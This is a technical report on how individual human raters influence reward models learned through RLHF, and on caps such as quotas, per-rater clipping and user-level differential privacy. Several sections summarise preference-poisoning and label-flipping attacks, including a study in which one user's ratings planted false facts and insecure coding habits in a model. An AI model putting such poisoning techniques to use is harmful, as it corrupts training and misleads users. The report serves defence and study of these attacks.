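# Limiting Each Rater's Influence on a Reward Learned from Human Preferences

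## How raters' judgements become a reward, and how one rater's influence is measured

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method of training AI systems, chiefly language models, on people's judgements of what the systems produce. Developers show people two answers to the same question, ask which is better, and fit a scoring function, called the reward model, to their choices. The reward model assigns a score to any answer, including answers that nobody has judged. Developers then train the system further to make high-scoring answers more likely. Research papers call the people who make the judgements "annotators", "labellers", "voters" or "users". In this report, "rater" covers all of these and means any person or account whose judgements are used to learn the reward.

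The procedure combines many raters' judgements into one reward, so it has to resolve their disagreements. Standard practice doesn't limit how far any single rater can shift the reward. A rater who labels a great deal, gives extreme scores, or is the only one to judge some answer can shift it much further than the others. A cap is a rule that guarantees an upper limit on that shift. Caps make the reward somewhat less accurate and disadvantage raters whose honest views are unusual.

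### From one comparison to a trained system

Suppose a rater reads a prompt $x$ and two answers, and marks one answer as better. Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, record this as a prompt, two answers and one binary label, with no field identifying the rater.

To turn such labels into scores, developers usually assume the Bradley–Terry model, which Ernst Zermelo introduced in 1929 and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry formalised in 1952. Each answer $y$ has a hidden score $r(x,y)$, and the probability that a rater prefers $y$ to $y'$ depends only on the difference:

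$$P(y \succ y') = \sigma\big(r(x,y) - r(x,y')\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

A gap of 1 between two answers' scores means raters choose the higher-scoring answer about 73% of the time, and a gap of 3 means about 95%. Adding the same constant to every score doesn't change these percentages, because the gaps stay the same.

Training looks for the scores that make the observed labels most probable. Write $y^+$ for the answer the rater preferred and $y^-$ for the other. Maximising the likelihood is then the same as minimising

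$$\mathcal{L}(r) = \sum_{(x,\,y^+,\,y^-)} \log\Big(1 + e^{-(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-))}\Big).$$

In a reward model for language, a neural network computes $r$, so a label on one prompt also changes the scores of answers to similar prompts.

Each label's influence is limited. If the current gap in favour of the preferred answer is $d$, the derivative of that label's term has size $1-\sigma(d)$, which always lies between 0 and 1. It is largest for labels that contradict the current scores. These effects add up, so sixty labels from the same rater can have a combined influence of nearly sixty.

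The last stage trains the language model, or policy, to earn a high reward without straying too far from where it started. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) gives a closed form for the ideal solution, in which the trained policy produces answer $y$ with probability proportional to $\pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)\,e^{\beta r(x,y)}$. Here $\pi_{\text{base}}$ is the starting policy, and $\beta$ sets how strongly training favours reward over staying close to that policy. If the difference in reward between two answers changes by $\Delta$, the odds between them change by a factor of $e^{\beta\Delta}$, so when $\beta$ is large, a small error in the reward causes a large change in what the system says.

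### What pooling does

The loss has one term per label, so a rater who gives more labels has more influence on the reward. For example, forty raters each compare answers A and B once, and thirty prefer B while ten prefer A. Another rater judges the same pair sixty times and picks A every time. (In practice, the sixty would be similar pairs spread over many prompts.) This gives 70 labels for A and 30 for B, so the fitted reward is higher for A by $\ln(70/30) \approx 0.85$, although 30 of the 41 raters prefer B.

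Halpern and colleagues describe the target of reward learning as the probability that a randomly drawn rater prefers one answer to the other. Training on pooled labels instead estimates the probability that a randomly drawn label marks that answer as better. The two probabilities are equal if every rater gives the same number of labels, or if the number of labels raters give is unrelated to their preferences. A developer who pools labels is relying on one of these conditions, usually without checking that it holds.

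The number of pairs a rater judges also affects which pairs the model fits most closely. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) proved in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that Bradley–Terry training minimises the mismatch between true and modelled preference on each pair, weighted by how often that pair appears in the data. These weights do not change what an ideal fit would recover if the Bradley–Terry model holds exactly. Otherwise, the fitted scores are a compromise, and a rater who judged many pairs of one sort shifts them towards fitting that sort well.

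Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call the rater's identity "hidden context" because it affects the labels but never reaches the reward model. They proved that, with hidden context, a sufficiently flexible Bradley–Terry fit ranks answers by their Borda count, a voting score equal to the average probability that an answer beats a randomly chosen alternative. In their example, a chatbot helps school students with college admissions, and most of the students who give feedback come from high-income families. Most of them would rather see other information than details of the Pell Grant, an aid programme for low-income students. Answers that mention the grant therefore get a lower reward, even though the information matters a great deal to the few who need it and is only a slight nuisance to everyone else.

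In theory, the gap between two answers' rewards should be smaller when raters disagree more. A 70–30 split gives a gap of 0.85, and a 95–5 split gives 2.94. Trained reward models may not preserve this difference. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) found that reward models separated the two answers about as widely where raters diverged as where they agreed, even after training on every individual label. Developers therefore cannot rely on a narrow gap to identify a judgement that was contested, or one decided by a single rater who supplied many labels.

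### The influence of a rater and the influence of a comparison

A rater's influence is the change in the learned reward when everything that rater contributed disappears from the data. If $r_D$ is the reward learned from the full data $D$, and $D_i$ is the part from rater $i$, the influence of $i$ on the score of an answer $y$ is

$$\big|\,r_D(x,y) - r_{D \setminus D_i}(x,y)\,\big|.$$

*Robust Sparse Voting* (Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2022) uses the same quantity for voters who score items directly, and takes the largest change over all items. Deleting a rater's data measures the effect of the judgements they gave. A stricter version replaces the data with the worst possible data to measure the effect the rater could have had.

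In the example with answers A and B, deleting the prolific rater leaves 10 labels for A and 30 for B. The gap falls from $+0.85$ to $-1.10$, a change of 1.95, which reverses the order of the two answers. With $\beta = 2$, this changes the odds between them by a factor of 49.

Deleting one of that rater's comparisons moves the gap by only about 0.014, so someone auditing the data label by label would find nothing alarming. Adding up this effect over all sixty comparisons gives about 0.86, less than half of the 1.95 change from deleting them all together. The sum is too low because each deletion leaves fewer labels for A, which makes the next deletion move the gap more.

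### Ten raters, a mean and a median

Robust statistics, which studies how estimates behave when some of the data are bad, has two standard measures of this kind of sensitivity. Both are easiest to understand with direct scores. Suppose ten raters score one answer. Nine give 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and so on up to 1.4, and the tenth gives 100.

| Estimate | All ten raters | Without the tenth | Influence of the tenth |
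| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mean | 10.9 | 1.0 | 9.9 |
| Median | 1.05 | 1.0 | 0.05 |

If the tenth rater gives a million instead of 100, the mean rises to about 100,000 and the median stays at 1.05.

The influence function describes the effect of adding a very small amount of data at one chosen value. For an estimate $T$ computed on a distribution $F$, *Stability and Accuracy Trade-offs in Statistical Estimation* (2026) gives it as

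$$\mathrm{IF}(z; T, F) = \lim_{t \to 0} \frac{T\big((1-t)F + t\,\delta_z\big) - T(F)}{t},$$

where $\delta_z$ puts all its weight on the value $z$. For the mean the calculation takes one line. The mixture has mean $(1-t)\mu + tz$, so the influence function is $z - \mu$, which grows without limit as $z$ does. For the median, all that counts is which side of the median $z$ falls on, so in ordinary cases the function is bounded. The largest absolute value it takes has its own name, the gross error sensitivity.

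The breakdown point is the smallest fraction of the sample that someone must replace to push the estimate arbitrarily far. Frank Hampel introduced the idea around 1970, and David Donoho and Peter Huber gave the version for finite samples in the early 1980s. The mean of ten scores has a breakdown point of 1/10, and this value shrinks to zero as the number of raters grows. Davies and Gather (2007), in *The Breakdown Point*, give the median's value as $\lfloor (n+1)/2 \rfloor / n$, which is 5/10 for ten raters. With four bad raters, the two middle scores still lie within the range of the honest ones. With five, one of the two middle scores can be bad, and changing it can move the median arbitrarily far.

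With a breakdown point of one half, a corrupted minority of raters cannot move the estimate without limit, but they can still move it. In *The Threshold Breakdown Point*, Ke and Avella Medina (2026) instead count how many data points somebody must change to move an estimate by a set amount. Suppose the tenth rater had given an ordinary 1.5. The median would still be 1.05. One corrupted rater could then move it by at most 0.1, two by 0.2, three by 0.3 and four by 0.4. If a shift of 0.25 is enough to change which answer the system prefers, three corrupted raters out of ten are enough to change it. These shifts depend on how closely the honest raters agree. If their scores were spread ten times as widely, the same number of corrupted raters could move the median ten times as far.

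### Measuring influence in a real reward model

Deleting each rater in turn and retraining would measure influence directly, but retraining a large model once per rater costs too much. Researchers therefore use an influence function for model parameters. If $\ell_j$ is the loss on comparison $j$ and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss, then giving comparison $j$ slightly more weight moves the fitted parameters $\theta$ in the direction

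$$-H^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta \ell_j .$$

The gradient says how hard the comparison pulls. The inverse of $H$ says how little the rest of the data resists in that direction.

Min and colleagues applied this to reward models built on Llama-3-8B, an open language model. They estimated each comparison's effect on the loss over a small validation set of trusted judgements. In a set of 15,000 comparisons, they flipped about 6.6% of the labels to favour longer answers and, in a separate run, about 4.2% to favour flattering ones. Their method was better at finding the flipped labels than several outlier detectors and GPT-4o. On the original data, people who checked 100 flagged comparisons judged 47 to be mislabelled, which is a useful rate for an audit. However, they did not judge the other 53 to be mistakes, although these were also among the labels that conflicted most with the trusted set. The method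 would have flagged different labels with a different trusted set.

Each rater contributes a group of comparisons, so measuring a rater's influence means measuring the effect of the whole group. In *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019) summed the estimated influences over a group and compared the total with the actual effect of deleting the group and retraining. On five datasets, with groups of 0.25% to 25% of the training data, the estimated and actual effects ranked the groups in nearly the same order (rank correlations of 0.89 to 0.99), though the estimate usually understated the size of the effect, as it does for A and B above. For groups made up of one crowdworker's contributions, the correlation was 0.77 to 0.86. The experiments used logistic regression, and the team also constructed counterexamples in which the correlation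 fails, so for a neural reward model the method is a decent way to find the most influential raters but can't reliably certify that none exceeds a limit.

### Three routes to large influence

The most obvious source of a rater's influence is the number of labels they contribute, but influence does not rise with that number at a fixed rate. *You Are What You Annotate* (2023) counted labels per rater in eight datasets and found that in four of them a small group had produced most of the examples. In one of the datasets that Koh and colleagues studied, a single crowdworker had written 35,000 of about 393,000 examples, yet across crowdworkers the number of examples did not predict the effect on test performance. In another dataset, labelled by simple rules that each always gave the same answer, the rules that labelled more did have more influence. This fits the arithmetic of the loss, where the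 effects of many labels add up if they lean the same way and largely cancel if they don't. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) computed a summary of its rating data twice, once with every pair counting equally and once with every rater counting equally, and the results differed by less than one point per category. Prolific raters are therefore a risk to check for, but not a problem in every dataset.

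A rater can also gain influence by giving larger scores. Multiplying all of one person's scores by a hundred preserves the order of the items and the relative distances between them, so the preferences are unchanged, but it multiplies that person's influence on a mean by roughly a hundred. This can happen unintentionally, as in Allouah and colleagues' example of scientific peer review, where some reviewers keep to "weak accept" and others reach for "strong reject" out of habit. Binary comparisons prevent the crude form of this problem by recording only which answer a rater prefers and discarding how much better it is. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that when hidden context is present, even unlimited comparisons are not in general enough to determine which answer has the higher average value to people. This is why the students who needed the Pell Grant could not register how much they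 needed it. Methods that fit a separate reward for each rater and then average the results make scale matter again, because a rater with very one-sided labels gets a reward with very large differences between answers.

A rater's influence is hardest to limit on items that few others have judged. Such items are common because ratings are almost always sparse, with each rater judging only a few items and few raters judging any given item. If the tenth rater in the table is the only one who scored an answer, the mean and median are both 100, and the median's breakdown point of one half gives no protection. Allouah and colleagues make this objection to classical robust statistics in general, and note that on a large platform some items will have no honest score at all. The Bradley–Terry model has a similar problem. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026)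 explains that an item that wins every comparison it enters has no finite best-fitting score, because the likelihood keeps rising as the score does. One rater can cause this by preferring an otherwise unjudged answer two or three times. In practice, developers add a penalty on large scores, which keeps the estimate finite, and the network's shared parameters tie the answer to similar ones. How far the lone rater can move the score then depends on settings that were probably chosen for other reasons.

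### Four kinds of rater

A cap applies to everybody, and the people it applies to differ in why their labels are unusual.

Careless raters are the simplest case. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) models a rater who pays attention with probability $\eta$ and otherwise picks at random. If attentive raters would choose an answer with probability $p$, this rater chooses it with probability $\eta p + (1-\eta)/2$. With $p = 0.9$ and $\eta = 0.5$, this probability is 0.7, so the fitted reward gap between the two answers shrinks from 2.20 to 0.85 but keeps its sign. Given enough raters, random carelessness weakens the learned reward but does not reverse it. Errors that come from a habit, such as always choosing the longer answer, do not average out.

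Sincere dissenters pay attention but disagree with other raters, and whether their labels count as errors depends on what the labels are for. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three possible purposes. Raters may be extending the designers' own judgement, in which case a label that departs from the designers' view is a mistake. They may be supplying evidence about some fact, in which case a lone dissenter may be wrong or may have noticed something others missed. Or they may have authority to decide, as representatives of a wider population, in which case a dissenting label counts as a vote. Methods of statistical quality control tend to rest on an unstated choice among these purposes. One family of models, which *Aggregate-then-Calibrate for Human-centered Assessment with Theoretical Guarantees* (2026) uses for comparison, gives each rater $u$ a reliability $\gamma_u$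 and sets the probability of preferring $i$ to $j$ at $\sigma(\gamma_u(s_i - s_j))$, where all raters share the scores $s$. Someone who consistently disagrees with the common ranking gets a reliability near zero, just like someone who answers at random. If the fit allows negative values, the dissenter's reliability can fall below zero, and their labels then count as evidence for the majority's ranking.

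Strategic raters misreport their preferences to get a result they prefer. Under a Borda-like rule, for example, a rater who likes A best, B second and C least may mark C above B to lower the score of A's main rival. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes such raters from the adversary in most work on corrupted data, who alters a share of the labels but has no preferences to serve. Because strategic raters misreport only when they can gain from it, changing the rule can change their behaviour.

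Coordinated raters are either several people acting together or one party with many accounts. Each rater or account can look ordinary and stay under any individual limit while the group's effect adds up. Fake accounts are plentiful, and Allouah and colleagues cite Facebook's removal of 15 billion of them in two years.

Labels often do not distinguish strategic raters from sincere dissenters. In the model that Kleine Buening and colleagues use, a truthful rater whose reward has parameters $\theta^*$ produces labels with Bradley–Terry probabilities under $\theta^*$. A strategic rater picks other parameters $\tilde\theta$ and produces labels with the probabilities that $\tilde\theta$ implies. On the same comparisons, a sincere rater whose reward has parameters $\tilde\theta$ would produce every possible set of labels with exactly the same probability. No statistical test on the labels can therefore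 tell the two raters apart, and collecting more labels of the same kind does not help. For example, somebody who mildly prefers cautious medical advice, but expects the other raters to favour bold advice, might mark the cautious answer as better almost every time. Their labels would look just like those of somebody who feels strongly about caution.

Other evidence can sometimes distinguish a manipulator from an honest dissenter. The labels may fit no coherent set of preferences, the rater may answer differently when misreporting gains nothing, or several accounts may change their answers together. Without such evidence, a developer can limit how much an unusual rater changes the reward, but the limit applies to honest dissenters and manipulators alike.

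## How far one rater can move a reward without a cap

An uncapped rater's influence depends on how many labels that rater supplies and how far each label can move the reward. Published datasets show roughly how many labels each rater supplies. The effect of each label is harder to estimate because most experiments report the number of corrupted labels but not how many raters it would take to supply them.

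### How many labels one rater supplies

*ResponseRank* (2025) reports that MultiPref, a public dataset of comparisons between chatbot answers, contains four judgements on each of its 10,461 pairs, made by 227 raters in total. That averages about 184 judgements per rater, or 0.44% of the total. The most prolific raters may have supplied far more, since a small group produced most of the labels in several other datasets.

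On any single pair, one rater's share is much larger. *Diverging Preferences* reports that three to five people judged each of the 12,000 pairs in HelpSteer2, another public dataset, so each rater supplied between a fifth and a third of the evidence on every pair they saw. Developers often collect only one judgement per pair. *ResponseRank* imitates this by training on one randomly chosen judgement from the four for each MultiPref pair. Each rater then supplies all the direct evidence on the pairs they label, and other raters' labels act as a check only where the pairs are similar.

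Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people for *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, asked each for six conversations with language models, and collected 68,371 scored answers. The average participant supplied fewer than 50 of these, or about 0.07% of the data, which is roughly a sixth of the average MultiPref rater's share.

The share of commercial preference data that each rater supplies is mostly unknown. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that professional workforces produce the datasets for the most popular language models, and describes industrial practice as closed. If a team of forty split the work equally, each rater would supply 2.5% of the data.

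### Two comparisons out of 57,477

In some datasets, a handful of comparisons can change the result. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) studied public leaderboards that rank language models by fitting Bradley–Terry scores to comparisons of their answers. It looked for the smallest set of comparisons whose removal would change which model came first.

Testing every possible set of comparisons would take far too long, so they used influence functions to estimate how much removing each comparison would change the gap between two models' scores. They then removed the comparisons with the largest predicted effect and refitted the scores exactly. The refit confirms every reversal they report, but the search can miss smaller sets whose removal would also reverse the models' order.

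| Leaderboard | Judges | Comparisons removed to change the top model | Share of data |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chatbot Arena | People | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
| Chatbot Arena | Language model | 9 of 49,938 | 0.018% |
| Vision Arena | People | 28 of 29,845 | 0.09% |
| Webdev Arena | People | 18 of 10,501 | 0.17% |
| Search Arena | People | 61 of 24,469 | 0.25% |
| MT-bench | Language model | 40 of 2,400 | 1.7% |
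| MT-bench | People | 92 of 3,355 | 2.7% |

The two comparisons that decided which model ranked first in Chatbot Arena were both upsets. GPT-4-1106-preview ranked second, but removing its losses to the models ranked 43rd and 45th moved it to first. Upsets affect the scores most. If a model has a 95% chance of winning, a loss affects its score 19 times as much as a win.

This is weaker evidence about rewards than it first appears. The top two models must have had nearly equal scores for two comparisons to decide their order. RLHF responds to the size of a score gap, so swapping two answers with almost the same reward hardly changes the trained system's behavior. Huang and colleagues also picked the two comparisons using the whole dataset, which an ordinary rater doesn't have. Deliberate manipulation took more labels in an earlier study they cite, where a few hundred extra votes among about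 1.7 million significantly changed the top rankings. Still, a few hundred votes is not much more than the average MultiPref rater supplied.

MT-bench was far more stable. Huang and colleagues suggest that its 80 carefully designed questions and expert raters may explain this. It also ranks only six models, and wider gaps between them would make the ranking more stable too.

### Why near-unanimous questions are fragile

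The Bradley–Terry model has a further weakness when almost all raters agree. It converts a probability $p$ into a score gap of $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. The slope of the gap is $\frac{1}{p(1-p)}$, which is 4 when $p$ is 0.5 and about 101 when $p$ is 0.99. A small change in a near-certain preference therefore changes the scores a lot, and those scores also determine the model's predictions about other pairs.

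Xu and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment*, worked out the consequences for three answers. Suppose raters prefer A to C with probability 0.99 and C to B with probability 0.02, and nobody has compared A with B. The model infers that comparison from the other two:

$$p_{AB} = \frac{1}{1 + \dfrac{(1-p_{AC})(1-p_{CB})}{p_{AC}\,p_{CB}}}.$$

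With these numbers, A leads C by 4.60 and B leads C by 3.89, so A leads B by 0.70 and the predicted probability that A is preferred to B is 0.67. If the learned value of $p_{AC}$ is off by about 0.01, this prediction can fall to 0.50 (at $p_{AC} = 0.9801$) or rise to 0.995 (at $p_{AC} = 0.9999$). The paper prints 0.96 for the second case, but its formula gives 0.995. At the original values, $p_{AB}$ changes about 22 times as fast as $p_{AC}$.

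One rater can cause a shift of this size. Suppose 100 raters compare A with C and 99 prefer A. If one of the 99 switches, A's lead over C falls from 4.60 to 3.89, and the predicted chance that a rater prefers A to B drops from 67% to 50%. If the raters had been split 50–50, the same switch would have changed the difference between A and C by only 0.04. The one rater who prefers C has even more influence, because without that rater the other 99 are unanimous and the best-fitting lead of A over C is infinite unless large scores are penalized.

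Such extreme responses occur only for particular combinations of probabilities. If all pairs of values for the two known probabilities were equally likely, Xu and Kankanhalli's formula implies that the response would exceed twofold in about 7% of cases and tenfold in about 0.3%. But the extreme responses arise when raters are nearly unanimous, as developers hope they will be about plainly dangerous requests, so the fragile cases may be concentrated where mistakes matter most. The penalties and shared parameters of real reward models also reduce these responses.

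### How many flipped labels it takes to steer a reward

*Preference Poisoning Attacks on Reward Model Learning* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) studies an attacker who flips some labels to make chosen outcomes score above others. On a safety reward model built from LLaMA-7B, flipping 0.3% of the labels succeeded almost every time. In many of the other tests, which covered simulated control tasks and product recommendations, similar success required flipping 1% to 10%.

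One ordinary rater may not be able to do this alone, even though the average MultiPref rater's 0.44% share is more than 0.3%. The attacker in that experiment could choose the most useful labels from the pool, while a rater can misreport only on the pairs they receive. How much this restriction protects the reward depends on how the developer assigns the pairs.

Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, derived a minimum number of flips. They studied direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that fits the language model to the comparisons without training a separate reward model. The reward is implicit in how much more likely training has made each answer. In their simplified version, a fixed list of features describes each answer, and the model learns one weight per feature. To move the weights to a chosen target, an attacker needs at least

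$$k \ge \frac{\lVert g \rVert}{2\tau}$$

flips. Here $g$ is the gradient of the honest data's loss at the target, and its length measures how strongly the honest comparisons pull away from it. The constant $\tau$ sets how closely training keeps the model to its starting point (it is the reciprocal of the earlier $\beta$). The bound holds because one flip changes the gradient by at most $2\tau$. Since $g$ is a sum over the honest comparisons, ten times as many of the same kind make it about ten times as long, and the attacker then needs about ten times as many flips.

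A similar rule applies when attackers add new comparisons to the data. *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences* (2025) analyses this attack, and Yang and colleagues summarise it as finding that the number of added comparisons needed grows in proportion to the size of the original dataset. Both results suggest that an attacker's share of the data matters more than the number of comparisons they control.

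Yang and colleagues also tested their attacks on 50 real comparisons, and flipping seven of them clearly changed the resulting policy. Those seven made up 14% of a very small dataset, and the team had chosen a target that seven flips could reach.

Larger datasets can also help an attacker. In *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment*, Kusaka, Saito and colleagues (2025) point out that when a dataset has many more comparisons than the reward model has features, many different sets of labels produce the same reward, so an attacker can choose the set that requires the fewest flips. In their experiments, an existing attack designed to lengthen answers flipped 5% of the labels and raised average length by 25% to 163%, depending on the model and dataset. Their method needed 8% to 13% fewer flips on a dataset of about 74,000 comparisons and 20% to 30% fewer on one of about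 161,000, though answers lengthened less on the larger one. It needed no fewer flips on a dataset of 3,820 comparisons.

One typical rater does not supply enough labels for these attacks. On the larger dataset, 5% is about 8,000 labels, and a 30% reduction brings that down to about 5,600. At MultiPref's average of 184 labels per rater, that would take about thirty raters.

In *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, Yang, Xu and Lai (2026) flipped 30% of 160,000 training labels to test defences. They call this a severe stress test, not an estimate of how common attacks are. When they flipped smaller shares, their defences could distort the results more than the attack did, so a modest number of flips did little harm in that simplified setting. However, Kleine Buening and colleagues proved that, in the worst case, a single strategic rater can ruin a policy.

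Raters can also shift the data without meaning to. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* reports that removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority's judgment of harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by more than 13 points out of 100. These figures measure the influence of a whole group, whose inconsistent answers leaned in one direction.

### What an ordinary user's ratings can do

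Many developers also train on ratings from the public. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025), a study led from MIT, tested whether one hostile user could exploit this. It reports results for Zephyr-7B-beta, an open language model, and checks them on Qwen 2.5-7B. The main experiments used 2,000 training examples, 10% of them poisoned and the rest from a public feedback dataset. Most of these experiments used KTO, which trains on single thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings.

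The team first tested an attacker with direct access to the training data. After training, the model chose a false statement about an invented entity in 97% of multiple-choice questions and gave the false account in 93% of open-ended answers. They then restricted the attacker to writing prompts and rating the model's own answers, as any user can. The model chose the false statement in 51% or 65% of multiple-choice questions, depending on the version of the attack, compared with 5% before training. A developer who tracked only general ability would have missed both attacks, because it barely changed. On TinyMMLU, a short test of general knowledge and reasoning, the model scored 63.2% before the direct-access attack and 62.9% after it, and stayed at around 60% after the restricted one.

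The restricted attack had less effect on what the model wrote in its own words. With up to 5,000 training examples, as many as 40% of them poisoned, the model's answers to open-ended questions about the invented entities and false financial news did not change. With 10,000 examples, half of them poisoned, it gave false answers 16% of the time. Insecure programming habits were easier to instil. With only 200 poisoned examples, the model wrote the vulnerable code in 60% of open-ended tasks. Under DPO, the rates for invented facts were about 11% in multiple-choice questions and 5% in open-ended answers. This is much weaker than the KTO result, although Hillel and colleagues call the two comparable.

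All these experiments fix the poisoned share of the data, and the study does not measure how much feedback a real user supplies. One determined person could plausibly supply 200 ratings, but those would make up 10% of the data only if the developer trained on 2,000 examples. The most informative test for a larger service mixed 100 poisoned examples with 10,000 ordinary ones. The model still chose false financial news 73% of the time, compared with 34% without poisoned data. In a training set of a million ratings, the same 100 would be 0.01% of the total, one hundredth of the smallest share in that test.

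Hillel and colleagues argue that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share. This seems to contradict the bound on label flips, but both can hold if an attacker's influence depends on how much honest feedback bears on the same question. In the bound, honest comparisons make the attack harder only to the extent that they move the learned reward away from the attacker's target. Ordinary ratings of recipes and essays have almost no bearing on an invented animal or a false report of a market fall, so thousands more of them would add little resistance. On a subject that many people rate, an attacker's labels would have to outweigh theirs. One user with a hundred ratings could therefore supply nearly all the feedback on an obscure topic while contributing a negligible share of the whole dataset.

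## Limits on how much each rater contributes

A developer can cap prolific raters directly by limiting how much of the data, or of each training step, comes from one person. Suppose one rater supplies 5,000 labels and 100 others supply 50 each. The prolific rater then holds half of the total weight. Survey statisticians summarise uneven weights like these as an effective number of raters,

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\big(\sum_i w_i\big)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2},$$

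where $w_i$ is the combined weight of rater $i$'s labels. With equal weights it would be 101. Here it is $10{,}000^2 / (5{,}000^2 + 100 \times 50^2)$, or about 4.

### Quotas, equal weights and clipping

A quota sets a maximum number of labels per rater, and the developer discards the rest. If the developer kept only the first 50, a manipulative rater could submit the most damaging labels first. *Plume* (2022) describes a Google system for private statistics that limits how many categories each user can contribute to and picks those categories uniformly at random. A developer can choose which of a rater's labels to keep in the same way.

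Equal weighting keeps every label but divides each label's weight by the number of labels its rater supplied. To compare these rules, suppose every label compares answers A and B, the prolific rater always picks A, and the other 100 raters pick B 70% of the time. Influence is again the change in the gap when we remove the prolific rater's labels.

| Rule | Labels used | Prolific rater's share | Effective raters | Score gap, A minus B | Prolific rater's influence |
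| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No limit | 10,000 | 50% | 4.0 | +0.62 | 1.47 |
| Quota of 500 | 5,500 | 9.1% | 60.5 | −0.56 | 0.29 |
| Quota of 50 | 5,050 | 1.0% | 101 | −0.81 | 0.03 |
| Equal weights | 10,000 | 1.0% | 101 | −0.81 | 0.03 |

The quota of 50 discards almost half of the data, which makes the reward noisier. Equal weighting avoids this, but it gives a rater who supplied one label as much total weight as a rater who supplied 50, and puts all of the first rater's weight on one pair. A mixed rule with quota $q$ avoids both problems by giving each label full weight if its rater supplied $q$ or fewer labels, and a weight of $q/n_i$ if the rater supplied a larger number $n_i$. This weighted loss equals the quota's loss averaged over the random choice of labels.

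With clipping, the developer adds up the gradients of all of a rater's labels during training and shrinks the total if it exceeds a threshold. In the example, when A and B have equal scores, each label has a gradient of size 0.5, so the prolific rater's total is 2,500 towards A and a typical other rater's is 10 towards B. A threshold of 25 cuts the prolific rater's total by 99% and leaves the others unchanged. It would also leave unchanged the total of a prolific rater who picked A 2,510 times and B 2,490 times, because those gradients nearly cancel, while a quota would still discard 99% of that rater's labels.

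Ganesh and Charles (2025), in *Fine-tuning LLMs with user-level differential privacy*, suggest setting the quota at the median number of examples per user, which would be 50 here. They chose this rule to balance lost data against the noise that privacy requires, so it may not suit a developer worried about manipulation. The rule can also discard most of a prolific user's data. Chua, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Privacy Unit! User-Level Differential Privacy for Language Model Fine-Tuning*, used about 240,000 emails from the company Enron. The median sender had written 2 emails, so the rule would have kept only 2 of the 5,049 written by the most prolific sender.

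All these rules require the developer to know who supplied each label, so the developer can't apply them to a dataset that records only a prompt, two answers and a label. *Practical Considerations for Differential Privacy* (2024) points out that this requirement conflicts with data minimisation, the practice of keeping as little personal information as possible.

### User-level differential privacy

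Differential privacy limits how much one person's data can change the outcome of a computation. Its purpose is to prevent anyone from learning about that person from the result, but the same limit restricts how far the person can steer the result. A randomised training procedure $M$ is $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-private at the user level if

$$\Pr[M(D) \in O] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D') \in O] + \delta$$

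for every set of outcomes $O$ and all datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ only in one person's data. A smaller $\varepsilon$ is a stricter guarantee, and $\delta$ is a tiny allowance for failure. Chua and colleagues describe a standard way to achieve this, which repeats four steps:

1. Group the data by person and draw a random batch of $n$ people.
2. For each person $i$, average the gradients over a sample of their records to get $g_i$. Someone with 5,000 labels now counts once.
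3. Clip the average to a maximum length $C$, replacing $g_i$ with $g_i / \max(1, \lVert g_i \rVert / C)$.
4. Average the clipped gradients over the batch, add Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma C/n$ to each coordinate, and update the model.

After clipping, adding or removing one person changes the sum of the gradients by at most $C$, and noise proportional to $C$ masks that change. Clipping alone limits a person's direct effect on each step, but altering one step also changes everyone's gradients in later steps, and for a neural network there is no simple bound on the total effect. With noise, the privacy losses from successive steps combine in a known way, so the privacy guarantee covers the whole training run.

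A quota can provide the same guarantee if the developer adds enough noise for the largest number of records a person may contribute. Chua and colleagues found that clipping per person usually gave slightly better language models than a quota at the same $\varepsilon$.

The guarantee is a useful cap on a rater's influence only if $\varepsilon$ is small. Suppose that, without a certain rater, training has a 1% chance of producing a reward that ranks a dangerous answer above a safe one. With that rater included, the definition allows a chance of up to 2.7% at $\varepsilon = 1$, 20% at $\varepsilon = 3$ and 99.97% at $\varepsilon = 8$. The formal guarantee therefore rules out almost nothing at $\varepsilon = 8$, although these figures are worst cases and clipping may keep the real effect much smaller.

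### Why protecting labels does not cap a rater

Much of the work on private preference learning protects single labels or records. For example, *Offline and Online KL-Regularized RLHF under Differential Privacy* (Wu, Thareja and colleagues, 2025) uses randomised response, which flips each label with probability $1/(1+e^{\varepsilon})$ before the developer sees it. This multiplies the effective sample size by $\big(\tfrac{e^{\varepsilon}-1}{e^{\varepsilon}+1}\big)^2$. At $\varepsilon = 1$, about 27% of labels are flipped, and 100 labels carry about as much information as 21 unaltered ones.

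Randomly flipping labels protects a rater's answer to any one question, but a persistent pattern across many answers can still be detected. In general, a guarantee of $\varepsilon$ per record weakens to $k\varepsilon$ for someone who contributes $k$ records. With $\varepsilon = 1$ and 50 labels, the factor $e^{\varepsilon}$ in the definition becomes $e^{50}$, which is too large to give meaningful protection.

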